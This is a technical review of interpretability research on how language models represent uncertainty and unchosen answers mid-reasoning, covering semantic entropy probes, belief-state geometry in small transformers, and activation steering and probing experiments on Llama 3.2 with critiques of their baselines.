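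In a further test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage that made each answer easy to find. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. This suggests that the probe was not just detecting questions on obscure topics.

One of the question sets contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy. For Llama 2 7B, probes on this set scored very highly even in the early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that they mainly detected the type of question rather than uncertainty about the answer. With longer answers, the probes more often worked best in the middle layers. The researchers attribute this to the last layers mostly predicting the next token, which in a full sentence often has little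 to do with the uncertain fact.

Semantic entropy, like any measure of uncertainty alone, doesn't identify the answers a model is split between. It is the same for an even split between Naples, Rome and Berlin as for an even split between Madrid, Lisbon and Vienna.

### Three ways to find where the answer shifts

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) applies the distinction between uncertain wording and uncertain answers within long chains of thought, again for reinforcement learning. Standard training gives a whole solution one score, so it also rewards any wrong steps in a solution that succeeds. One remedy is to fork the solution partway through and compare the results of the branches. Forking takes a lot of computation, and the model learns almost nothing from a fork where the answer is already settled.

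The study defines the value of a prefix as the chance that the model ends with the correct answer if it continues from there:

$$V^*(t) = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid x,\ y_{\le t}]$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y_{\le t}$ is the reasoning so far. To estimate $V^*$, the researchers sampled 16 continuations from each of up to 128 line breaks per text and checked the answers. $V^*$ is the correct answer's share of the outcome distribution, so it stays the same if the likely answer switches from one wrong number to another.

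They then tested three readings that need far less sampling, all meant to find the boundaries where the model's expected answer changes most.

The first reading interrupts the model. At each boundary, the researchers appended a short phrase such as "So the final answer is" and recorded the 20 most likely tokens at the start of the answer. They compared the distributions at successive boundaries, $p$ and $q$, by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of each from their midpoint $m$:

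$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

If the probabilities of two answers change from 90/10 to 20/80, the midpoint is 55/45 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is about 0.28 nats. Identical distributions give zero, and the maximum is 0.69. The probability of any one answer can change by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}$, which is 0.74 in this example, where the actual change is 0.70.

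This guarantee applies to the answer the model gives when interrupted and forced to answer, which may differ from the one it would reach by continuing. On the binary-digits problem that Bogdan and colleagues studied, continuations were already moving towards the right answer while forced answers were still always wrong. The reading also covers only the first token of the answer, so it cannot distinguish two numbers that begin with the same token.

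The second reading uses the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final step to it. This gives a provisional next-token distribution for that layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the technique unreliable on some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because layers may represent the same feature differently.

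In the belief-shift study, the researchers inserted the text's final answer after each boundary and recorded its log-probability at each layer. The score is the distance between successive profiles of these log-probabilities. For example, if the values at three layers go from (−6, −3, −1) to (−6, −1, −1), the distance is 2, although the last layer has not changed. The profiles can be computed only once the final answer is known. Because they track only the answer on the base path, they can show that this answer became more or less probable, but not which alternative was competing with it.

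For the third reading, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write continuations in which the reasoning became more confident, carried on as before (neutral), or expressed doubt. They measured how activations changed from the 16 tokens before the cut to the 16 after it, and subtracted the average change in the neutral continuations. They then averaged the results for the doubtful continuations to get a direction in activation space. The score at a boundary is how far the activation there extends along this direction, so it contains no information about what the competing answers are.

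### How well the readings worked

OLMo-3.1-32B-Think correctly answered 588 to an AIME 2025 problem on the area of a heptagon. The first reading and next-token entropy were each used to select ten places to fork. The absolute changes in $V^*$ at those forks totaled 1.56 for the first reading and 0.44 for entropy. All ten of the first reading's forks came in the first 26% of the text, where the model set up a calculation, got it wrong and corrected it. Six of the entropy forks came between 76% and 87% of the way through, where $V^*$ was already 1 and only the wording was still uncertain.

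Much of the total of 1.56 could be noise. With 16 continuations and a true value of 80%, two successive estimates differ by about 11 percentage points on average even if nothing has changed, so ten forks anywhere in such a stretch would score about 1.1. There is stronger evidence that choosing forks by entropy wasted six of them, because the answer was already settled at those points.

The wider comparison used four models on AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each method chose ten boundaries. The researchers drew straight lines between the values of $V^*$ at those points and added up the errors at all the boundaries. The table gives the lowest error among the versions of each reading, so lower is better:

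| Benchmark and model | Learned direction | Logit lens | Asking for the answer | Next-token entropy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Gemma-4-E4B | 2.513 | 2.617 | 2.606 | 2.612 | 1.742 |
| AIME, OLMo-3-7B | 4.502 | 4.641 | 4.680 | 4.682 | 3.203 |
| AIME, Gemma-4-31B | 4.595 | 4.585 | 4.626 | 4.696 | 3.459 |
| AIME, OLMo-3.1-32B | 4.335 | 4.378 | 4.371 | 4.409 | 3.091 |
| GPQA, Gemma-4-E4B | 4.815 | 5.114 | 5.087 | 5.089 | 3.542 |
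| GPQA, OLMo-3-7B | 7.089 | 7.375 | 7.415 | 7.489 | 5.725 |
| GPQA, Gemma-4-31B | 5.294 | 5.129 | 5.265 | 5.344 | 3.968 |
| GPQA, OLMo-3.1-32B | 6.143 | 6.108 | 6.185 | 6.241 | 4.760 |

The learned direction came first in five of the eight comparisons, on both benchmarks for the two smaller models and on AIME for OLMo-3.1-32B. The logit lens came first in the other three. Asking for the answer never came first, but it beat entropy in all eight, sometimes by only 0.002. The learned direction had more chances to come first because it had more versions than the other methods, but the count is still five to three if only the version fitted on separate maths problems is included.

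All the margins are small. On AIME, the average error was 4.168 for random placement and 2.874 for the best possible choice. The learned direction averaged 3.999, which closed about 13% of that gap. Asking for the answer closed about 7%, and entropy about 5%. The best possible choice is an unfair target because it was made using the noisy $V^*$ estimates. Even so, the readings located only some of the turning points.

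In reinforcement learning, placing forks by the first or second reading gave the best average maths score on all three models tested. On OLMo-3-7B, for example, the score was 23.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best alternative.

### Uncertainty that does not require opening the model

Whether a measurement uses activations or outputs does not determine whether it concerns the answer or the wording. Asking the model for its answer and computing semantic entropy both concern the answer, but they use only the model's outputs. Next-token entropy is a function of the last layer's activation, so uncertainty about wording is also present inside the model.

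A probe on activations may predict the outcome distribution better than next-token entropy does simply because the probe measures uncertainty about the answer, while entropy measures uncertainty about the next word. The model's outputs might still reveal everything the probe found. A fairer baseline would be the distribution of answers the model gives when its reasoning is interrupted and it has to answer.

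The two internal readings beat that baseline on average, but the baseline used only one token of the answer. In a training experiment on OLMo-3-7B, using four tokens instead of one raised the average maths score from 23.3% to 26.8%, so the baseline could probably be made stronger. On AIME, GPT-5.5 rated the importance of each step from the text alone and did as well as asking the model, with an average error of 4.069 against 4.071.

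Asking for the answer gives only limited evidence about unchosen paths. The added phrase is eight or nine tokens long, and the model runs all its layers on each token. If "3% profit" still had a high probability after this phrase on the book problem, the model could produce the unchosen answer from that prefix, but it might have computed the answer while processing the phrase, so the activation at the fork may not have contained it.

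## Small transformers trained on a process whose hidden states are known

Two contexts can give the same probabilities for the next token but very different probabilities for later ones. If a model's activations reflect that difference, they contain information about later tokens that the output at that step does not show. This is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can calculate what information an ideal predictor would have at each point. Researchers can calculate it exactly for artificial sequences generated by a known process, then compare it with the activations of a small transformer trained on those sequences.

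### Belief states

A hidden Markov process moves at random between states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are S0 (about to emit 0), S1 (about to emit 1) and SR (about to emit a random bit).

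The belief state $\eta$ is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states. Before any symbol arrives, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. S1 always emits 1, which contributes 1/3 to the probability of seeing a 1, and SR emits it half the time, which contributes 1/6. S0 never emits 1. The total is 1/2, so the process was in S1 with probability 2/3 and in SR with probability 1/3. After emitting the symbol, the process moves from S1 to SR or from SR to S0, so the new belief is 1/3 for S0, zero for S1 and 2/3 for SR.

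In general, let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$. Multiplying by more matrices gives the probability of any longer string:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n \mid \eta) = \eta\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_n)} \mathbf{1}$$

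Everything on the right except $\eta$ is a fixed property of the process. The belief state therefore determines the probability of every possible future, so the observer can forget the symbols that led to that state.

The next symbol alone reveals much less:

| Symbols seen so far | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
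| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 0% |

Next-token entropy is at its maximum in all three rows, so neither it nor any other measure computed from the next-token probabilities can distinguish them.

### Why next-token training might produce them

A model trained only to predict the next token still benefits from keeping these cases apart. If the next symbol is 1, the one after it is certain to be 0 following 0, 1, 1, but 0 and 1 are equally likely following 1, 0, 1. A model that had discarded the difference would predict that symbol less accurately. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes the general result that the smallest optimal predictor groups pasts together exactly when they lead to the same prediction of the whole future.

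Shai and colleagues can appeal to a theorem about recurrent networks, which carry only their current state forward. It says that a recurrent network that predicts each next token as well as possible must hold everything from the past that matters for the future. A transformer, however, can reread earlier tokens. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that a perfect next-token predictor can have a final vector that is not a belief state. In the three-state example, the last layer could produce the same vector after 1, 0 as after 0, 1, because the correct prediction is 50/50 in both cases. Later positions never read the last layer's output, so next-token training does not reward keeping anything there beyond what the next prediction needs.

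*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about attention and adds a training objective to address it. The model must also predict its own next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. In theory, a model that meets both objectives perfectly must have belief states in its final layer.

Training can also stop well short of optimal prediction. On a path-finding task, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary transformers learned to pick one of the branches at random. The theory is therefore a hypothesis to test in transformers. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the belief state should be present somewhere across the layers at each position, though not necessarily in the last layer.

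### What the trained models contained

Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and 64-component activations on sequences of up to ten symbols. They calculated the correct belief state for every possible input, then fitted a linear map from activations $a$ to belief states $b$:

$$b \approx W a + c$$

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step it stays in its current state 90% of the time, then emits that state's own symbol 85% of the time. The possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the linear map recovered this fractal from the final layer. When the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it was not a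 product of the architecture alone.

Results on Mess3 cannot show whether a model represents belief states or only next-token predictions, because the belief state can be worked out from the next-token probabilities. Under Mess3's transition probabilities, the chance that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and likewise for B and C. A good predictor's last layer must therefore contain the belief state in some form, and the finding is that a linear map can read it.

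The second process, RRXOR, does separate them. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and then starts again. An observer who knows where the cycle is and has just seen a first bit of 0 knows that the next two bits will be 00 or 11. After a first bit of 1, they will be 01 or 10. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the two cases share no two-bit continuation.

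The researchers tested how well two measures predicted the distances between the model's representations of different belief states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. This is good evidence that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can hold information about later tokens that is not in its current output.

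No single layer contained the full RRXOR belief state in linear form. The researchers could read it only after joining the activations from all layers. Joining them also gives the regression more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. A probe on one layer of a larger model could therefore miss a belief state that is spread over several layers.

Belief states were linearly readable in the trained networks, but the task does not require this. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. They did not test whether their own models used the representation to update beliefs.

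*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 forms such a representation. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes all the symbols at once. The model's attention block added up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, giving distant symbols less weight. In one version of the process, the weight was multiplied by 0.55 for each step further back. The sum only approximated the correct belief, and the feedforward block then brought the representation close to the true geometry.

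Even the RRXOR result doesn't show that a model represents particular alternative paths. After a first bit of 0, the belief state amounts to "one bit drawn, and it was 0". The model has to infer its place in the cycle, because no single symbol reveals it, but it doesn't need to work out in advance that a second 0 would make the third bit 0 and a second 1 would make it 1. It can calculate the third bit once the second arrives, and only for the value that arrived.

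### Larger models and more natural text

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked how a model could fit belief states about many uncertain things at once. They trained transformers on five independent three-state processes run in parallel, with their outputs combined into a single token at each step. A joint belief over all combinations of hidden states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need ten. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, so the models had learned to track the processes separately. As with Mess3, each belief corresponds to exactly one next-token distribution, and the experiment does not test for information beyond the next token.

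*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes a more natural test. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. The active direction was the hidden state. From one token to the next, it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. Because the steering rule was known, Jerpelea could calculate an ideal observer's belief about the hidden state at every token.

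A linear map from the best layer matched that belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The map's most probable state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit comes from identifying the current state from the words it produces. Only the remaining 0.08 can be attributed to learning which states can come next, the part of the fit that matters most for unchosen paths. The two models performed the same before the first switch in each document, where learning this doesn't help.

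Pretrained models also appear to form beliefs of this kind from a prompt. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's activations came to lie along curved surfaces that reflected the mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions moved to the new mean quickly, but their spread took about 300 more numbers to settle. Here too, the beliefs in the activations are also visible in the output, in the model's next-number probabilities.

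*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes could read beliefs about a user's flight preferences from the middle layers of fine-tuned models. The probes could not establish whether those beliefs affected the models' choices.

In all these cases the researchers knew which hidden variable to look for. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B without that knowledge. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose activity formed a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as a belief over three or more states would, then tested whether a point's position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on points near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three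 random control groups did.

Only one group also had a steering score above all the controls. That group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. But its advantage disappeared in the interior of the shape, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is still unknown whether models trained on natural text hold belief states of this kind.

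### Looking for a belief in a chain of thought

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a forum post from a mentorship programme, applied the idea to written reasoning. In it, Gemma-3-27B reasoned through 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, each reduced to the correct answer and one wrong answer. The correct answer came first in exactly half of the questions, so guessing would score 50%; the model scored 86%.

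The study trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from a single activation, at each of the last 100 tokens and at a range of layers. All tokens from a question were kept on the same side of the train-test split, so probes could not score well by memorising questions. The reasoning chains averaged 260 tokens. Probe accuracy was close to chance until the last 40 tokens, then rose slowly, and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The study concluded that the model keeps no linearly readable, evolving belief about the answer and mostly computes it at the end by attending to everything it has written. The answer was readable earlier with a different prompt, but that prompt told the model to choose an answer first and then work out its confidence.

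The late success proves little because a chain of thought has often stated its conclusion by the last few tokens, and the study had no baseline that predicted the answer from the text alone. The early failure is more interesting but also has other explanations. With only 500 questions and activations of about 5,000 components, the probes could easily have missed a weak signal. They also tested for a single direction meaning "the first answer is correct" across unrelated questions, but a model might have represented "nitrogen" as the answer without yet linking it to the first position. Each probe read one layer at one position, so it would have missed a belief spread over several, as in RRXOR.

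The forum result may also apply mainly to questions that a model has to work through. On recall questions, Boppana and colleagues could decode the answer early with probes, in one case before the prompt had ended.

The forum study also differed from Shai and colleagues' work because its probes predicted the correct answer, which is the same at every token of a chain. A belief state changes as the text goes on, and it would include the chance that the model ends up wrong. On the book problem, the correct answer remains 3% profit even after the word "loss" has made 3% loss the likely result. The outcome distribution is a closer equivalent to a belief state. Zur and colleagues estimated it by resampling Llama and then tried to predict it from the model's activations.

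Nobody knows the true hidden states behind natural text, so researchers have no correct belief to compare a model's activations with. Shai and colleagues point out that even for a realistic board game, a full belief state would need more dimensions than a model's activations have, so a model could hold only a compressed version. The definition of a belief state is also too easy to satisfy when a model writes its own reasoning. The model is the source of the later tokens, so any activation that identifies the prefix would count as a belief state.

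A belief state also summarises the possible futures without listing them. In the three-state process, the belief after 1, 0 is three numbers. Combined with the transition matrices, which a trained model would have to hold in its weights, they give a 50% chance that the next two symbols are 01, and 25% each for 10 and 11. The belief itself does not contain these strings. Similarly, a belief state just before "loss" in the book problem might encode that the cost is 25.00 and that the direction of the subtraction is still undecided. That would be enough to work out where both branches lead, even if the model had not yet done either subtraction.

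## Steering and probing Llama 3.2 in the middle of its reasoning

Zur and colleagues presented their study of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in July 2025, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They resampled the model at every token of a few worked problems to estimate the outcome distribution $o_t$. They then tried to steer the model to a different answer from each point in its reasoning by changing its activations, and trained probes to predict $o_t$ from a single activation. They concluded that "models implicitly represent the space of possible paths".

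### Pushing the model towards "3% profit"

The correct answer to the book problem was B, 3% profit, but the model answered D, 3% loss. Zur and colleagues built a steering vector towards B by sampling 500 solutions that ended in B and 500 that ended in another answer, then subtracting the second group's average activation from the first's. This method is called difference-in-means steering. Each layer and token position gives a different vector, so they picked the one that best predicted whether held-out solutions ended in B, based on its dot product with an activation from each solution. The best vector came from layer 12 at token 200 and was right about 80% of the time.

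They then returned to the base path. Starting at each token $t$ in turn, they added the vector to the activation there and to the activation at every token the model generated afterwards, and sampled ten continuations. Steering success is the share of these that ended in B, minus the share that would have done so anyway:

$$\text{success}_t = \frac{\text{steered continuations ending in B}}{10} - o_t(B)$$

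If nine of the ten end in B and B's unsteered share is 50%, the success is 0.4.

Steering success was fairly high until token 114, where the model wrote "loss", and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. The unsteered probability of B collapsed at the same token. Across all tokens, steering success and this probability had a correlation of $R = 0.57$, with both on logarithmic scales. The researchers repeated the analysis on three more questions, about a shop assistant's sales, the size of a concert audience and a diagnostic kit for a retrovirus. The average correlation across all four questions was 0.64. They interpret this as showing that steering works best while the model has not yet committed to an answer.

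The researchers used only four texts, which they picked for being uncertain. They sampled ten solutions to each candidate question and kept the question only if the most common answer came up four to six times. This makes sense for studying forks, since analysing one base path can take millions of tokens, but it means the results don't show how often such forks occur. The filter is also noisy. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 70% of the time, the question would still pass about a third of the time.

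The correlations also rest on less data than the number of tokens suggests. On the book problem, both curves are high before "loss" and low after it, so much of the correlation comes from a single event. A success rate from ten continuations has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Subtracting the base rate can also make the success rate zero or negative, where the logarithm is undefined, and Zur and colleagues do not report how they handled such values. On the other hand, the subtraction lowers the correlation, because success cannot exceed 0.1 when B already has a 90% share, and the correlation was still positive.

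### A constant push against a changing text

After token 114, the text favors a loss. The model has written that it will calculate "the loss" and goes on to write "Loss = CP - SP", where CP is the cost price and SP is the selling price. Steering from a later token does not change this text, and the model can still attend to it. So the vector may fail because of the text already written, whether or not the model has made any hidden decision.

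Later work by two of the same researchers makes this more precise. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as a belief in one of two options, $c$ or $c'$. Text in the prompt supplies evidence, while steering shifts the prior, the belief the model starts with. Both add to the logarithm of the odds:

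$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt that favour $c$, and $m$ is the steering strength. The researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to data. Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before $c$ becomes as likely as $c'$, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the model needs only 4 examples.

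They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mainly with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt held up to 128 example answers in character, for instance as a narcissist. They fitted the equation on some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at $r = 0.98$. The equation also predicted how many examples the model would need before its behaviour switched ($r = 0.97$).

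Bigelow and colleagues did not apply the equation to chains of thought, but a step like "Loss = CP - SP" plausibly acts as evidence in the same way. If so, one can work out what Zur and colleagues should have seen. Let $p$ be the unsteered probability of B, and let the vector always add the same amount $c$ to its log odds. The gain in probability is then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(e^{c}-1)}{1 + p(e^{c}-1)}$$

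With $c = 2$, this gives:

| Unsteered probability of B | Steered probability | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 4 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |

The push is the same in every row, but it looks powerful while B is still plausible and useless once the text has made B very unlikely, since ten continuations will often contain no B when its chance is 7%. When $p$ is small, the gain is close to $6.4p$, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so a constant push would produce a positive correlation by itself.

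This supports Zur and colleagues' claim that steerability tracks uncertainty and offers a reason for it, but it removes most of the result's apparent evidence about unchosen paths. On this account, steering success depends on the odds of B, which resampling had already measured, and would be the same whether or not the activations held any step of the route to B. For example, a model steered towards "profit" can do the subtraction afterwards. Zur and colleagues also call steering success "a promising estimate of uncertainty", but their measurement needs ten continuations at every token plus $o_t$ itself, so it saves no computation over resampling.

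The equation describes only averages over many prompts and only a choice between two options. Steering changed the log odds in proportion to $m$ only within a certain range. It usually worked in just one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. The 3B Llama model has not been tested this way, so the table is a prediction for that model rather than a fit to its data.

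Steering sometimes affects a model's commitment to an answer more than changing the text does. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two ways of making a model keep or abandon an answer it has just proposed. One changes the wording so that the proposal sounds more certain or more hesitant. The other keeps the wording and steers a confidence direction at the last token of the proposal. Steering at the higher strength worked better than either way of changing the text for lowering confidence, while adding a confident sentence worked better for raising it. Hidden activations can therefore affect commitment separately from the wording, which is the kind of effect Zur and colleagues were looking for. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because the word "loss" changed both the text and the activations.

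### A vector taken from finished answers

Token 200 is near the end of a solution. Zur and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were easiest to tell apart where "the final answer likely already appears in the generated text", rather than at the forks. The vector may therefore capture whether the model has already written "3% profit" or "3% loss", rather than which answer it is heading toward. Token 200 also falls at different stages in different solutions, so one may have finished while another is still calculating. This could be why the classifier was right only 80% of the time.

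Two papers give evidence that this distinction matters. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* reports that models represent past and future behaviour differently, so probes trained on final answers predict future behaviour poorly. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) finds that the best activations for building a steering vector reflect what the model is about to do more than whether the target answer appears in the text.

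A vector from finished answers might also just make the model more likely to write the letter B. Zur and colleagues added it at every generated token, including the answer itself. The collapse at token 114 seems to count against this explanation, because the model writes the letter after the fork, when the vector is still being added, whichever token the steering starts from. But if the text has made D almost certain, moderately raising the chance of B will also fail to change the answer.

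*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that could distinguish between these explanations. The test kept the task the same but swapped which label stood for which answer. Unsteered models followed the new labels. The effect of steering did not reverse, so part of it was tied to the literal label rather than to an abstract idea of the correct answer. An equivalent test on the book problem would relabel "3% profit" as D and check which way the old vector pushes the model's answer.

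Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, avoided the problem of finished answers by building their vectors from activations recorded before the model began reasoning. They took these activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" from five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They also shuffled which answer was option A, so the vector could not encode the letter. Adding the vector during the reasoning often flipped the model's answer, and did so more often than adding an orthogonal random vector of the same length.

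In some of the flipped cases, the model gave correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion, which could happen if the vector acted mainly on the final answer. In others, it stated a false premise that supported the flipped answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which steering the answer token alone would not cause. Cox and colleagues don't establish how much of the effect comes from steering the last few tokens, but suggest testing this by switching the vector off before the answer.

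Their random vectors also flipped answers, levelling off at around 50%, about the rate expected from a model guessing between two options. Zur and colleagues report no random-vector control. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain their main result, because a damaged model should have picked B more often after the fork, when its normal rate was close to zero. But without the control, it is hard to say how much of the steering's success before the fork was specific to B.

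Steering has had mixed results on models trained to reason. Cox and colleagues had little success changing the answers of one such model. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that steering with vectors taken from before generation began changed whether such models decided to call an external tool, while an unrelated vector of similar size changed none of the decisions.

Even a well-chosen steering vector can distort a model's predictions. Using lists of numbers, Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift Llama 3.2 1B's belief about the numbers' average from 300 to 500. They added half of the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The model's predictions moved towards 500 but became far more spread out than they should have been, because the beliefs lie along a curve and the straight line cuts across it. Following the curve kept the spread close to normal. So failing to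 steer with a straight vector is weak evidence that an alternative is absent, and succeeding may have unintended side effects.

### Predicting the outcome distribution from one activation

The probing experiment tests more directly what the activations contain. Zur and colleagues took ten multiple-choice problems from AQuA, including the book problem, and trained a linear probe to predict $o_t$ from the activation $h_t$, using KL divergence as the loss.

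For comparison, they gave the same texts to Gemma 2 2B Instruct and trained a second probe to predict Llama's outcome distribution from Gemma's activations. They reasoned that both models understand the text, but only Llama's activations also reflect how Llama makes its decisions. If Llama's activations gave better predictions, they would contain information that a reader could not easily get from the text.

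| Predictor of Llama's outcome distribution | KL loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's activations, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma's activations, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

Both probes did best in the middle layers, roughly 6 to 10. In later layers the loss stayed low for Llama but rose for Gemma.

Predicting an even split gives a loss of 0.11 when the true split is 73/27 and 0.19 when it is 80/20. When one answer is certain, giving it a probability of 90% produces a loss of 0.11, and giving it 83% produces a loss of 0.19. Both probes were far better than a uniform guess, and the gap between them is real but modest.

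The last row of the table also reveals how uncertain the texts were. For $K$ possible answers, the loss of a uniform guess is

$$\mathrm{KL}(o_t \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln K - H(o_t)$$

AQuA questions have five options. If those were the only outcomes counted, a loss of 1.53 would imply an average entropy of $\ln 5 - 1.53 \approx 0.08$ nats. This could mean an even split between two answers at about one token in nine and a settled answer everywhere else. If unclear answers were counted as a sixth category, the average would be 0.26 nats, about the entropy of a 93/7 split. So at most tokens, predicting $o_t$ probably meant identifying an answer that was already settled.

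This makes the uniform guess an easy baseline to beat. The majority baseline's loss of 0.85 is hard to interpret because it depends on how much probability the baseline gives to the other answers, which Zur and colleagues do not report. The baseline must give them some, because predicting 100% for one answer makes the KL divergence infinite whenever any other answer has a share above zero.

A more demanding baseline would predict each text's average outcome distribution at every token. Suppose seven of the ten texts have a settled answer throughout. In the other three, two answers are split 70/30 in the first half, and the second is certain after a fork. A uniform guess would have a loss of 1.52, almost exactly the reported figure, while predicting each text's average would have a loss of 0.10. This example is invented, but it shows that a probe could reach about 0.11 just by identifying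 the problem.

Averaging over all tokens also hides the loss at the tokens that matter most for unchosen paths. In a text of 200 tokens, a probe with a loss of 1.0 at the ten tokens around the fork and 0.06 elsewhere would have an average loss of 0.11. Zur and colleagues do not report the loss near forks separately.

The paper defines $o_t$ to include continuations in which other tokens replace the one at position $t$, while $h_t$ is the activation at that token, after the model has read it. At the fork, token 114, the probe therefore has to predict the distribution from just before the choice using an activation that already reflects "loss". Success there would be striking, because the activation would still contain the odds of a route that had just become very unlikely. It would have to be measured separately, since one token in 200 barely affects the average.

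### Training and testing on the same texts

Zur and colleagues tested their probes on "a held-out validation set of token indices", but they do not indicate that they held out whole problems. If they did not, a probe could be tested on the token at position 60 after being trained on the tokens at positions 59 and 61 of the same text.

Those neighbours usually have almost the same outcome distribution, which is why averaging them improved the estimates in *Forking Fast*. A probe can do well because of this similarity without finding anything general about the model's future. On the book problem, it would do well by learning to tell whether a token comes before or after "loss". Any feature that differs between the two halves of the text would work, such as position or whether the topic is the cost price or the loss. The probe has plenty of freedom to find such a feature, because activations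 in this Llama model have 3,072 components, which gives a probe with five outputs more than 15,000 weights, and the book solution is only around 200 tokens long.

Leakage between neighbouring tokens is less of a problem for the comparison with Gemma than for the absolute losses. Both probes used the same validation tokens, and Gemma's activations also differ before and after "loss". Leakage can explain why both losses are low, but it doesn't obviously explain why Llama's is lower. It could contribute to that difference if the tokens of a text are easier to tell apart in Llama's activations for reasons unrelated to its future answers.

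Boppana and colleagues ran a stricter test on the much larger DeepSeek-R1, training probes on some MMLU questions and testing them on 528 others. A linear probe on a single token's activation identified the model's final answer only 31.9% of the time. An attention probe, which learns to weight and combine the activations from all tokens so far, identified it 88.0% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, roughly chance.

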